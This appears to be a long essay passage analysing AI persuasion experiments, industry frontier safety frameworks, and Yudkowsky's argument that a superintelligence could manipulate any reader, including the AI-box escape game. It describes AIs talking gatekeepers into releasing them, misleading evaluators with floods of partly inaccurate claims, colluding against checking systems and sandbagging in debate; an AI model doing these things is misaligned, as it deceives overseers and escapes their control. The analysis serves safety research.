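| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
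| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restriction removed the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. The figure for the uncoached debaters comes from the first experiment, so it is less directly comparable.

Imposing the delay was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already finished, the new target was

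(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

The debaters averaged 51 words by the measure used for this target. A model that had averaged 60 words halfway through would get a target of 42 for the second half. This method matches only the average length, so single messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. The final average was 55 words, slightly over the target.

At one bit per character, the restriction cut each message by 81%, from about 1,760 bits to 330, but reduced the AI's persuasive effect by only about 30%. Even at 330 bits, there are far too many possible messages for anyone to inspect them all in advance.

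The test can't show whether the length or the delay mattered, because the researchers changed both together. Separating the two effects would also have required an AI that wrote short messages immediately and one that wrote long messages slowly. A wait of a minute and a half might bore people or give them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages left people less chance to argue back.

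If the length of the text persuaded people, the engineer who has to approve the hospital software should ask for a shorter report. If they were persuaded because they had no time to think, she could keep the long report and read it slowly.

Participants' ratings of their partners give some support to the length explanation. Under the restriction, ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of how well the partner understood them each fell by 6 to 7 points. Participants also rated the restricted AI as 7.5 points more human. The delay may have had some effect too, since a tedious wait could explain the drop in enjoyment.

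When the AI had no more words or speed than the coached debaters, it was about as persuasive as they were. These models' advantage therefore seems to have come from the quantity of text rather than from finding sentences that no human would have thought of. This may not hold for a superintelligence, which might choose 55 words far better than any debater could.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they contain more claims. They used an automated system to count checkable claims, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12.

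Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysis found no clear remaining difference between humans and AI. With the restricted AI excluded, humans were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (95% confidence interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). With the restricted AI included, they were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive (interval from 0.1 less to 3.0 more).

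A correlation across 13 averages can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the groups differed in many other ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study of 76,977 British participants by several of the same researchers, provides better evidence because it randomly assigned the AI one of eight instructions about how to persuade in each conversation. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did drawing out the listener's own experiences, a method canvassers use.

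The instruction to use facts also raised the number of claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions in that project, and 75% for models with their developers' own training.

Each additional claim seems to add less persuasion than the one before. In the earlier project, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2. The earlier conversations averaged only 5.6 claims, so the 0.30 figure mostly describes people who had heard few claims. The later results fit a curve on which each doubling of the number of claims adds a constant amount of persuasion. Comparing the two versions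 of the AI puts that amount at about 2.6 points, but this estimate is rough because it attributes the whole difference between them to claims.

On the same curve, another 2.6 points would require 74 claims. The unrestricted AI used roughly 48 words per claim, if its conversations had the typical six turns. At that rate, 74 claims would take about 15 minutes to read at an average speed, longer than the typical conversation lasted. An AI could use fewer words per claim, as the restricted AI did with about 28, but readers' time and patience seem likely to limit how much an AI can persuade by adding text.

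The number of claims may also partly explain why conversations persuade people more than a static message does. In the earlier project, the static message had 200 words, while conversations lasted seven turns on average, so people who conversed with the AI probably read several times as much. They also got replies to what they had said.

It is still unclear why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, whatever the arguments are.

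These explanations matter for whether the practice is manipulation. It is fair to persuade a reader by adding relevant facts, but not by impressing them with the length of a list. An engineer who reads that a program passed three hundred tests could be responding to what the tests cover or only to the number.

### When the claims are false

More claims would help readers if the claims were true and relevant. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers'. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made an AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

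The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options they had tested would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out disagreeing by 26.5. It would make 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (about 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the study's average conversation.

When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims than a model given the usual instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

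In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, as strongly as accurate claims were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, with an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89.

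An evaluator can pick a few of a report's checkable claims at random and look them up, which participants in these conversations had little chance to do. If 30% of the claims are inaccurate, checking five would expose at least one error 83% of the time. Such checks catch only false claims, so they would not reveal a one-sided selection of true ones.

### Training, size and personal information

Several other factors that make an AI persuasive seem to work partly by increasing the amount of information it gives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The persuading AI then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.3 points and also increased the number of claims they made. A small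 model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Picking the best of 12 candidates applies at most 3.6 bits of selection per reply, or about 25 bits over seven replies. The gain for models with their developers' own training was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much. These results show that weak selection using an imperfect prediction has a modest effect. They are weak evidence of what an AI could do if it predicted people's reactions much more accurately or searched much further.

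Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect on how persuasive they were. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, so a developer's later training can matter more than a tenfold or even a hundredfold increase in scale.

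The results also give a rough picture of how persuasiveness changed over time. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points, the March 2025 version by 11.8, and the newer models in the later experiments by about 14. The designs were similar but not identical, so part of the last increase may come from differences in the issues or instructions.

Having more facts to offer increased these models' persuasiveness much more than having information about the participant, which added only 0.4 points on average. No method of using that information added more than one point, including giving the model a participant's own explanation of their views and training it on data about age, gender and politics.

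### Donations and fading effects

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues involved money, because changing an answer on a scale is easy and costs nothing. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity in earlier years. A control group had an unrelated conversation.

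The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. But the sums were tiny, and people may behave differently when they have more to lose.

This experiment did not include a restricted AI, so it can't show that the amount of text was responsible. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, because this type of information had worked well in earlier research on political action. They also cite findings that conversations full of information can be better at changing people's opinions than at getting them to act. The number of claims may therefore matter less for behaviour than for opinions.

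Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again. For most of them, the gap was closer to ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. A new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment showed no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

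The decline fits the earlier project, where between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This makes a single political conversation long before an election less worrying. But daily conversations with an AI might renew the effect, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Fading also protects an evaluator less than a voter. If the engineer approves the release at the end of the afternoon, the hospitals will install the program even if she has doubts a month later. Waiting a few days before approving it would help only if much of the effect fades in that time, which nobody measured here.

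### From survey participants to evaluators

Nearly everyone the AI tried to persuade in these experiments was an ordinary person paid to take part in an online study. They had no training in resisting misleading arguments and faced no consequences for accepting one. An engineer is in a much stronger position if she knows that the AI may be unreliable, has a day to examine its report and can run the program herself. Experiments on people who judge AI output are a better guide to how much those advantages help.

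The engineer could be harder to persuade than a voter when she can test a claim, but easier when she can't. People usually bring values and loyalties to a political question, which give them some reason to resist, while the engineer has no loyalties about whether a login module is sound. She may also depend on the AI for most of what she knows about the module, whereas a voter has heard about taxes and hospitals for years.

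People who disagree at the start are not necessarily careful, and they can still be persuaded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. They had more room to move on the scale, so the larger shift doesn't show that they were more gullible.

The experiments also measured averages, while the argument about superintelligence concerns whether any message could badly mislead a particular person. An average shift of 14 points could mean that a few people changed their minds completely or that everybody shifted slightly. It is also weak evidence about rare messages, because the AI systems were trying to persuade many people of ordinary political positions, not searching for a sentence that would make one reader abandon her job.

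### Manipulation as a dangerous capability

Several developers now include manipulation among the severe risks they assess. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its safety framework that September. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model would call for special precautions if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. Google calls this definition exploratory. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. It did not reach the level that calls for special precautions or the warning threshold that comes before it.

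Akbulut and colleagues describe the experiments behind that assessment. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

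In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet both versions changed people's views and willingness to sign a petition by similar amounts, and both did better than the cards. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already held, but not at reversing those views or getting people to stake money. The model did worst on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's views.

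People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly.

The eight tactics they counted also include false promises, social pressure and invented urgency, but not overwhelming people with claims. A model that persuaded people only through the number of its claims could therefore score zero on manipulative tactics. The test would still detect its effect on beliefs, but would not show whether it had informed people or worn them down.

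The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

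OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework again lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but it gives detailed capability tiers only for cyberattacks and weapons, and it favours monitoring after release over testing before it. Monitoring may catch an organised influence campaign, but it comes too late if an engineer has already approved a dangerous program.

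Anthropic also covers harmful manipulation in the compliance framework it published in December 2025. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of severe risk. Other tests measure how willing models are to persuade instead of how effective they are. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, four leading models nearly always tried to persuade when asked to argue for controversial or conspiratorial positions. They tried less often when the topic was plainly harmful. In a later round of tests, GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse.

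Google classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which people use a model to influence others on a large scale. It has a separate category for a model that misleads its overseers, which covers whether the model can get around basic oversight and understands its situation well enough to do so. OpenAI's category for loss of control is closer to the case of the hospital software. One of its warning signs is a model that can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review. This measures how well a model can hide a flaw in code, but not whether it could write a report that persuades the expert to stop looking.

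## The argument that a superintelligence could manipulate any reader

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems shifted people's opinions on political questions. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence, using only text, could get almost anyone to do something they had firmly resolved never to do. Nobody can test this directly because no superintelligence exists. The case for his claim rests on a chain of reasoning and a role-playing game in which a person plays the AI.

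The reasoning needs five premises:

1. Some inputs would lead a given person to act against her own aims.
2. Some of those inputs fit within the permitted channel.
3. A superintelligence could find one of them with little trial and error.
4. The person could not reliably notice it, or commit herself in advance against it.
5. Moving that one person is enough to cause serious harm.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the premises were independent, the conclusion would have only a 33% chance. Given the same 80% figures, the actual chance is probably higher, because the premises tend to be true together. An AI that understood the engineer well enough to find the right message would probably also know how to keep her from noticing it.

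Premise 1 has a mild and a drastic version. In the mild version, an engineer might act against her own aims by releasing an unsafe program because she believes a false review. Nobody doubts that this can happen. Yudkowsky means the drastic version, in which, for example, an engineer who has sworn never to connect the AI to the internet knowingly connects it. Sceptics mostly attack the drastic version, but a company releasing hospital software also has to worry about the mild one, which requires much less of the AI.

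### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky set out the claim in 2002 as a dialogue between two people. One suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other answers that people are not secure even if the hardware is, and that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The first insists that he could always say no. The second offers to test this, and the offer became the AI-box experiment.

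Twenty years later, Yudkowsky claimed more broadly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a sufficiently powerful system could use any medium-bandwidth channel to build up to overpowering capabilities. By "channel" he means any way of affecting the world, not only text that somebody reads. In his usual example, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the products. That person doesn't know an AI is involved, so we can't infer much from the example about how a warned engineer would respond. But Yudkowsky adds that an AI much smarter than people probably needs only to produce output that humans look at. He doesn't say how many bits "medium" means.

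He expects careful people to lose because they don't understand their own minds. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the full design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. MIRI's essay treats the human mind as similarly unfamiliar, and mentions optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of how strangely it can behave. If so, the engineer might read a message, know it was meant to manipulate her, and still not understand why it worked.

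In a 2026 dialogue by Yudkowsky, a sceptic and a more experienced contestant take a quiz about what a superintelligence could do. The sceptic says, for example, that nobody could read a secret encryption key off a device by filming its power light, but researchers have already done this. They recovered a 378-bit key from a phone by filming the light on a pair of speakers connected to the same USB hub, because the light's brightness varied slightly with the phone's power use. Another attack, Rowhammer, flips bits in a computer's memory by rapidly accessing nearby cells. A program can use it to break a rule that it has been mathematically proved to obey, because the proof assumes that the memory works normally.

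These examples are good evidence against calling something impossible just because one can't see how to do it. They don't show that everything is possible. The quiz includes one feat, practical faster-than-light travel, that Yudkowsky thinks no superintelligence could manage.

The last question in the quiz is what a superintelligence could do to a person by talking. The experienced contestant suggests thinking of the brain as software and asking what it guarantees. Human minds don't guarantee, for example, that they will never accept a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises, or that a bad idea will never spread from one brain to the next. On this view, the engineer's stubbornness gives her little protection, because a superintelligence would look for routes she never thought to defend.

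One weakness in the comparison with software is that attackers can usually practise on an identical machine, but there is no identical copy of the engineer. Even the attack on the power light requires the device to keep using its key for about an hour. Some readers of the dialogue also objected that the security researchers had demonstrated their attacks in public, whereas the only demonstration Yudkowsky offers for human minds is a game whose transcripts are secret.

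### The AI-box experiment

In that game, two people talk over a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other, the gatekeeper, plays the person who can let it out. In March 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI and promised his gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, $10 if the AI stayed in. That July he promised David McFadzean $20. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

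After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol, which in some ways makes it harder for the AI player to win. The AI player may not make the gatekeeper any real-world offers or threats. The release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it, so the AI player does not win by tricking him into typing the words, or by getting him to accept something, such as a blueprint, that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but he may argue illogically, drop out of character or simply keep refusing for two hours.

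Other rules favour the AI player. That player decides the result of any test of the imaginary AI, so the gatekeeper can't catch the AI in a lie. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game immediately skips ahead a week. He may not talk to friends during the game. An engineer with a real report can run the program, think overnight and ask a colleague, so the game leaves out much of what makes an evaluator careful.

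The players also agree to keep the conversation secret unless both consent to reveal it. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read a transcript would say the arguments wouldn't have worked on them. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real AI.

After people began offering him thousands of dollars, Yudkowsky played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

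Tuxedage, a member of the website LessWrong, took up the game in 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once in each role, after losing an earlier game as the AI. For the win as the AI, Tuxedage accepted $20 to play and another $40 for succeeding. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports two later losses at higher stakes, one after two and a half hours and 13,000 words, the other after five hours and 17,000 words.

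More than a decade later, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) described giving in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a human of roughly equal ability. The two played for no money and didn't announce the game on LessWrong beforehand, though they understood the official rules to require it.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
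|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell, 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean, 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three later opponents | Thousands of dollars | One released, two held out |
| Tuxedage | First opponent, 2013 | – | Held out |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage, 2013 | – | Held out |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic, 2013 | $20, plus $40 for a win | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei, 2013 | $300, and $750 for a win | Held out |
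| Tuxedage | Anonymous, 2013 | $300, and $750 for a win | Held out |
| Ra | Datawitch, 2024 | None | Released |

The AI got out in five of these eleven games. This fits the impression in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a sceptical essay, that the AI wins about half the time. But people are more likely to write about a game when something surprising happens. At least two commenters on Datawitch's post mention in passing that they had won as gatekeepers, and one wonders how many such games go unreported. Adding just those two games lowers the AI's share to five in thirteen. Tuxedage, who knew of many games, called AI wins the exception.

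The AI also seems to win less often when more money is at stake. It got out in one of the five games played for hundreds or thousands of dollars, and in four of the other six. The gatekeeper who gave in during one of Yudkowsky's high-stakes games later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. Eleven games are too few to settle whether the money matters, and the high-stakes games differed in other ways. Alexei, for example, had negotiated the right to decide the facts of the imaginary world, and believed he would have lost without it.

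Low stakes seriously weaken the wins as evidence. A gatekeeper who types the losing phrase knows that no superintelligence will get loose, and may even welcome a result that makes people take AI safety more seriously. A commenter on Datawitch's post offered to play gatekeeper and risk at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. The AI player would need only about a 9% chance of winning to break even, but the commenter predicted that nobody would accept.

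Sceptics also compare the game with prisons, where inmates have years to talk to their guards and hardly ever persuade one to let them out. The essay on *The Lord of the Rings* makes a similar point with an imagined case in which Yudkowsky is locked up for tax evasion. If a few hours of talk could overturn a firm commitment, we should see it happen more often outside the game. This seems right about human persuaders, and it suggests that the gatekeepers lost because of something special about the game. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would be far better at persuasion than any prisoner.

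For the same reason, the AI players' defeats don't refute Yudkowsky. His argument requires only that a superintelligence could win, and it might win where a human failed. A human's success would be strong evidence if the gatekeeper had as much reason to refuse as a real one would, but nobody has shown that this was true in any of these games. Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". They come from a handful of secret games, and his policy was to play only against people who advocated confining an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded.

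The games do show that people are bad at judging how persuadable they are. The two opponents who beat Tuxedage had put their chances of losing at 2% and under 1%, and both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate one's chance of being persuaded. Tuxedage, who played the AI, was no better at forecasting, having expected to win with 90% and 85% probability, and later admitted to misreading Alexei's personality despite knowing him beforehand.

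### Whether people are that gullible

The best-developed objection to premise 1 comes from cognitive science. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and six colleagues argue that people have evolved ways of guarding against misinformation. If believing others had usually harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, and communication would not have survived. People therefore judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they check what the speaker says against what they already believe. Sperber and his colleagues call this vigilance and stress that it is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust.

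Hugo Mercier, one of the six, develops the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they match what people already think. He also discusses brainwashing and subliminal messages, which frightened many people in the 1950s but turned out to have little power. Mercier thinks that people whose more sophisticated reasoning is disrupted fall back on rejecting what they hear. If he is right, a confused or exhausted engineer would be harder to persuade of anything new.

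This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a few words can control anyone. But Mercier's evidence is mostly about messages that people wrote for large audiences, and Premise 1 requires only that some possible message would work on a particular person. Evolution has exposed human minds to almost none of the possible messages. The image studies give a partial parallel, since carefully aimed changes misled people whose vision copes well with random ones. It would be surprising if human judgement had no comparable flaws, although making someone misname an animal is a much smaller effect than making her betray her employer.

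An AI can also win a vigilant reader's trust through work that looks honest. If a system has reviewed 200 programs correctly, the engineer has good grounds to think it competent, and a vigilant person would trust it more than she did at first. But she can't directly see whether it means well, and she has no experience of judging that in a machine. People have had a very long time to learn to spot human liars, using cues such as their relatives, reputations and nervous voices.

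### Whether the message would fit

Premise 2 is the easiest for people to make false, because they choose the channel. If the engineer receives only a yes or a no, the AI cannot send her an argument, so Yudkowsky's drastic scenario fails, although she may still believe a false "yes". A 300-word report contains far more than the 100 bits at which Christiano would expect attacks to exist, so for free text, premise 2 depends mostly on premise 1.

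Between these cases, people disagree about how little text would be enough. Yudkowsky later proposed a harder version of the AI-box game, in which the gatekeeper may end the game at any moment and has told friends that he will do so immediately, so the AI player can count on only one opening sentence. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but he thought he had a decent chance of winning against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI confined.

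The chat software would have limited that sentence to about 500 characters, or roughly 500 bits of ordinary English. One reply was that superior intelligence must stop helping below some length, since even the best possible single character won't convince anyone of anything. This seems undeniable, so "any channel" is too strong. Nobody knows whether the limit is nearer to five words or fifty.

### Finding the message without practice

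An AI can't use a message that would corrupt the engineer unless it can identify that message. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue raises this point about premise 3. He says there may be some secret series of words that would work on a particular person, but it doesn't follow that even a superintelligence could work it out from that person's social media profile.

Suppose one message in 10<sup>30</sup> would corrupt the engineer, and the message that works is different for every person. To find hers, the AI needs about 100 bits of information about her. MIRI's essay points out that a bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to come much closer to that limit than people do. A 17-word email contains about 100 bits, but if she is writing about a login module, very few of them concern her weaknesses,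 so the AI might have to read much more.

Manipulating a particular reader is much easier if people share most of their weaknesses. The AI could then learn those weaknesses from what millions of other people have written, or from its conversations with other users, and would need only a few more bits of information to choose the right one for her. It would still need practice, but it wouldn't have to practise on her, just as Gaziv and colleagues produced their misleading images without practising on their viewers.

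The engineer's state of mind is harder to learn from a distance. She may have slept badly or just read about a similar security hole, and the AI can't see this. If her reaction depends on such details, one carefully prepared message could easily fail. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the AI doesn't need to predict her every thought, any more than a strong chess player needs to predict every move. That answer is much more convincing for a conversation, where the AI can adjust after each reply, than for a single report, particularly if a clumsy attempt would make her suspicious.

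Current systems give little support to the idea of a message perfectly fitted to its reader, since giving them personal information about the reader has made them barely more persuasive. In 2023, the economist Tom Cunningham predicted that language models with the architecture of that time would probably not write anything more persuasive than a skilled human could. He noted that social scientists had warned of "hyper-persuasive" technologies for a century and had been wrong every time.

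Cunningham was wrong to expect skilled humans to keep up, since AI systems have beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations. But the AI systems' lead depended on writing more and faster, and most of the effect on opinions faded. So far, he has been right that nothing hyper-persuasive would appear. He explicitly left superintelligence out of his forecast, so neither result bears directly on premise 3.

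Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, wrote that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky, who seems to expect that AI will already be superb at manipulating people by the time it can do research that transforms the world.

Christiano gives several reasons for expecting superhuman research at least as early as superhuman manipulation. If developers want AI to do research, they will train it mainly for that and build tools to help. Many AI systems can work together on a research problem, while an attempt to manipulate a judge in a debate may come from one system alone. He also believes, though only weakly, that humans may be easier to beat at research than at manipulation because research is a very unnatural activity for them.

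If he is right, there may be a period when AI can help people find ways to check its successors, before any system can manipulate a careful reader. The length of that period matters a great deal, and Christiano expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. He also offers no reason to think that premise 3 would stay false afterwards.

### Deciding in advance to refuse

The natural reply to premise 4 is that a person can always say no, even if she loses the argument or can't follow it. In the AI-box game, a gatekeeper who types the same refusal for two hours can't lose, and several gatekeepers have won.

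In Yudkowsky's 2026 dialogue, the sceptic is sure that he is too stubborn to be manipulated. The other contestant suggests that a superintelligence might want him to believe this, because someone who thinks he is immune will keep talking to it without taking other precautions. He would then think he had beaten the AI by refusing it, even though his refusal served its purpose.

This is a sensible warning against overconfidence, and researchers could test whether people who feel immune to manipulation take fewer precautions. But it is a weak argument for premise 4, because if giving in and refusing both count as possible successes for the AI, nothing the reader does could be evidence against the claim. The better test is whether she does anything harmful. If she refuses to connect an AI to the internet, she has kept it offline, whatever her reason for refusing.

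A better answer is that readers can refuse permanently only when their role allows it. The gatekeeper only has to say no, but the engineer has to release safe programs and hold back unsafe ones, so she has to say yes fairly often. If she refused everything, the hospitals would get none of the safe programs, and the company would have no reason to consult the AI. She can firmly resolve never to connect the AI to the internet, but she can't do her job if she resolves never to believe it.

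The engineer therefore needs to notice when a particular report is misleading, and Yudkowsky doubts that she could. MIRI's essay argues that the consequences of a powerful AI's proposals depend on parts of the world that people don't fully understand, so nobody can tell by inspecting a proposal whether its consequences will be good. If the engineer could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI would be weaker than people in that field and less useful to them.

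Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says that in almost every kind of practical research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. That is true of a test input that crashes the hospital program, but not of a claim that the program has no serious flaws. So both men may be right about different outputs, and premise 4 looks much weaker for the crashing input than for the claim of safety.

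### What one person can do

Even if an AI corrupts the engineer, her company may stop her. The AI-box protocol has no such check, because one gatekeeper can release the AI alone. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which the AI player must convince a committee, or in which one gatekeeper can report a secret conversation to the others. He had no time to run them himself and left them for others to try.

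Critics of the game argue that a competent organisation would require at least several gatekeepers, because a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person. One reply was that extra gatekeepers add little to a very weak barrier. On this view, a committee is, to a superintelligence, just a larger physical system made of several similar brains.

That reply assumes the members have similar weaknesses. MIRI's essay gives some support for this, since it describes human judges' mistakes as regular and predictable. But if people mostly have different weaknesses, the AI must find a separate message for each member, or one message that works on all of them.

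This makes the five premises hard to defend together. If weaknesses are common to everyone, the AI can find the engineer's without practising on her, but other people can also discover them more easily and warn her. If weaknesses are personal, she is less likely to know her own, but the AI has to learn much more about her, and a second reader becomes a real obstacle. A superintelligence might cope with either case, but the claim would still be harder to defend for a company with several independent reviewers than for a lone gatekeeper.

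Organisations can also limit the damage after somebody gives in. A commenter on Datawitch's post compares this to fire safety. Builders assume that somebody may start a fire, so they put walls between rooms and leave gaps between buildings. In the same way, computer centres could regularly check that their machines are running only the software their operators ordered. A company could install new software in one hospital before the others, which would help against a flaw that appears quickly, but not against a security hole that nobody uses for a year.

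Yudkowsky isn't reassured because, in his protein example, the AI doesn't have to corrupt the best-protected person if it can use a stranger who has never heard of the project. If each person independently had only a 5% chance of being susceptible, an AI that could approach 100 people would have a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one who was. Premise 5 therefore depends on who else the AI can contact and what those people are able to do. Yudkowsky needs the full claim that a superintelligence could manipulate *any* reader only when the channel leads to one well-chosen person. In his 2026 dialogue, he adds that such a channel is rare in practice, because developers run modern AI systems on computers connected to the internet, even during training.

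### Changing the rules of argument

Barstad argues that whether a superintelligence could manipulate humans depends on who the readers are, what they are judging, and what rules the arguments have to follow. He objects to treating the claim as simply true or false, and calls it a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simple description that hides details one can't safely ignore. He compares a superintelligence to magicians who set rules for other magicians, such as a ban on playing cards. The rule-setters know which tricks each rule would prevent, and a superintelligence might likewise know which rules make people hard to fool.

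Barstad also proposes a way to test the rules. Suppose the company asks one AI for the most convincing argument that its program is safe, and another for the most convincing argument that it isn't. Both must follow the same rules, such as keeping every step short enough for a person to judge without knowing the conclusion. If reviewers accept both arguments, at least one AI has fooled them and the rules are too loose. The company learns this without knowing which side is right, and can tighten the rules and try again.

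Rules that pass this test could still happen to allow a convincing argument for a falsehood and none for the truth, and Barstad accepts that passing doesn't guarantee good answers. He also assumes that the AI systems try to score as highly as they can. If both preferred that the company release the program, the second could deliberately argue badly, which would make the rules look stricter than they were.

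Yudkowsky expects something like this to happen. MIRI's essay argues that sufficiently intelligent AI systems could cooperate against the people who set them to check one another, by reasoning about each other's code. Christiano replies that early systems will be too messy to understand one another in that way. He adds that developers don't have to rely on the systems' goals, since they can keep training until they find a system that raises compelling objections to another's proposals. This plan seems reasonable as long as people can recognise a compelling objection, but an AI might also mislead the people judging the objections.

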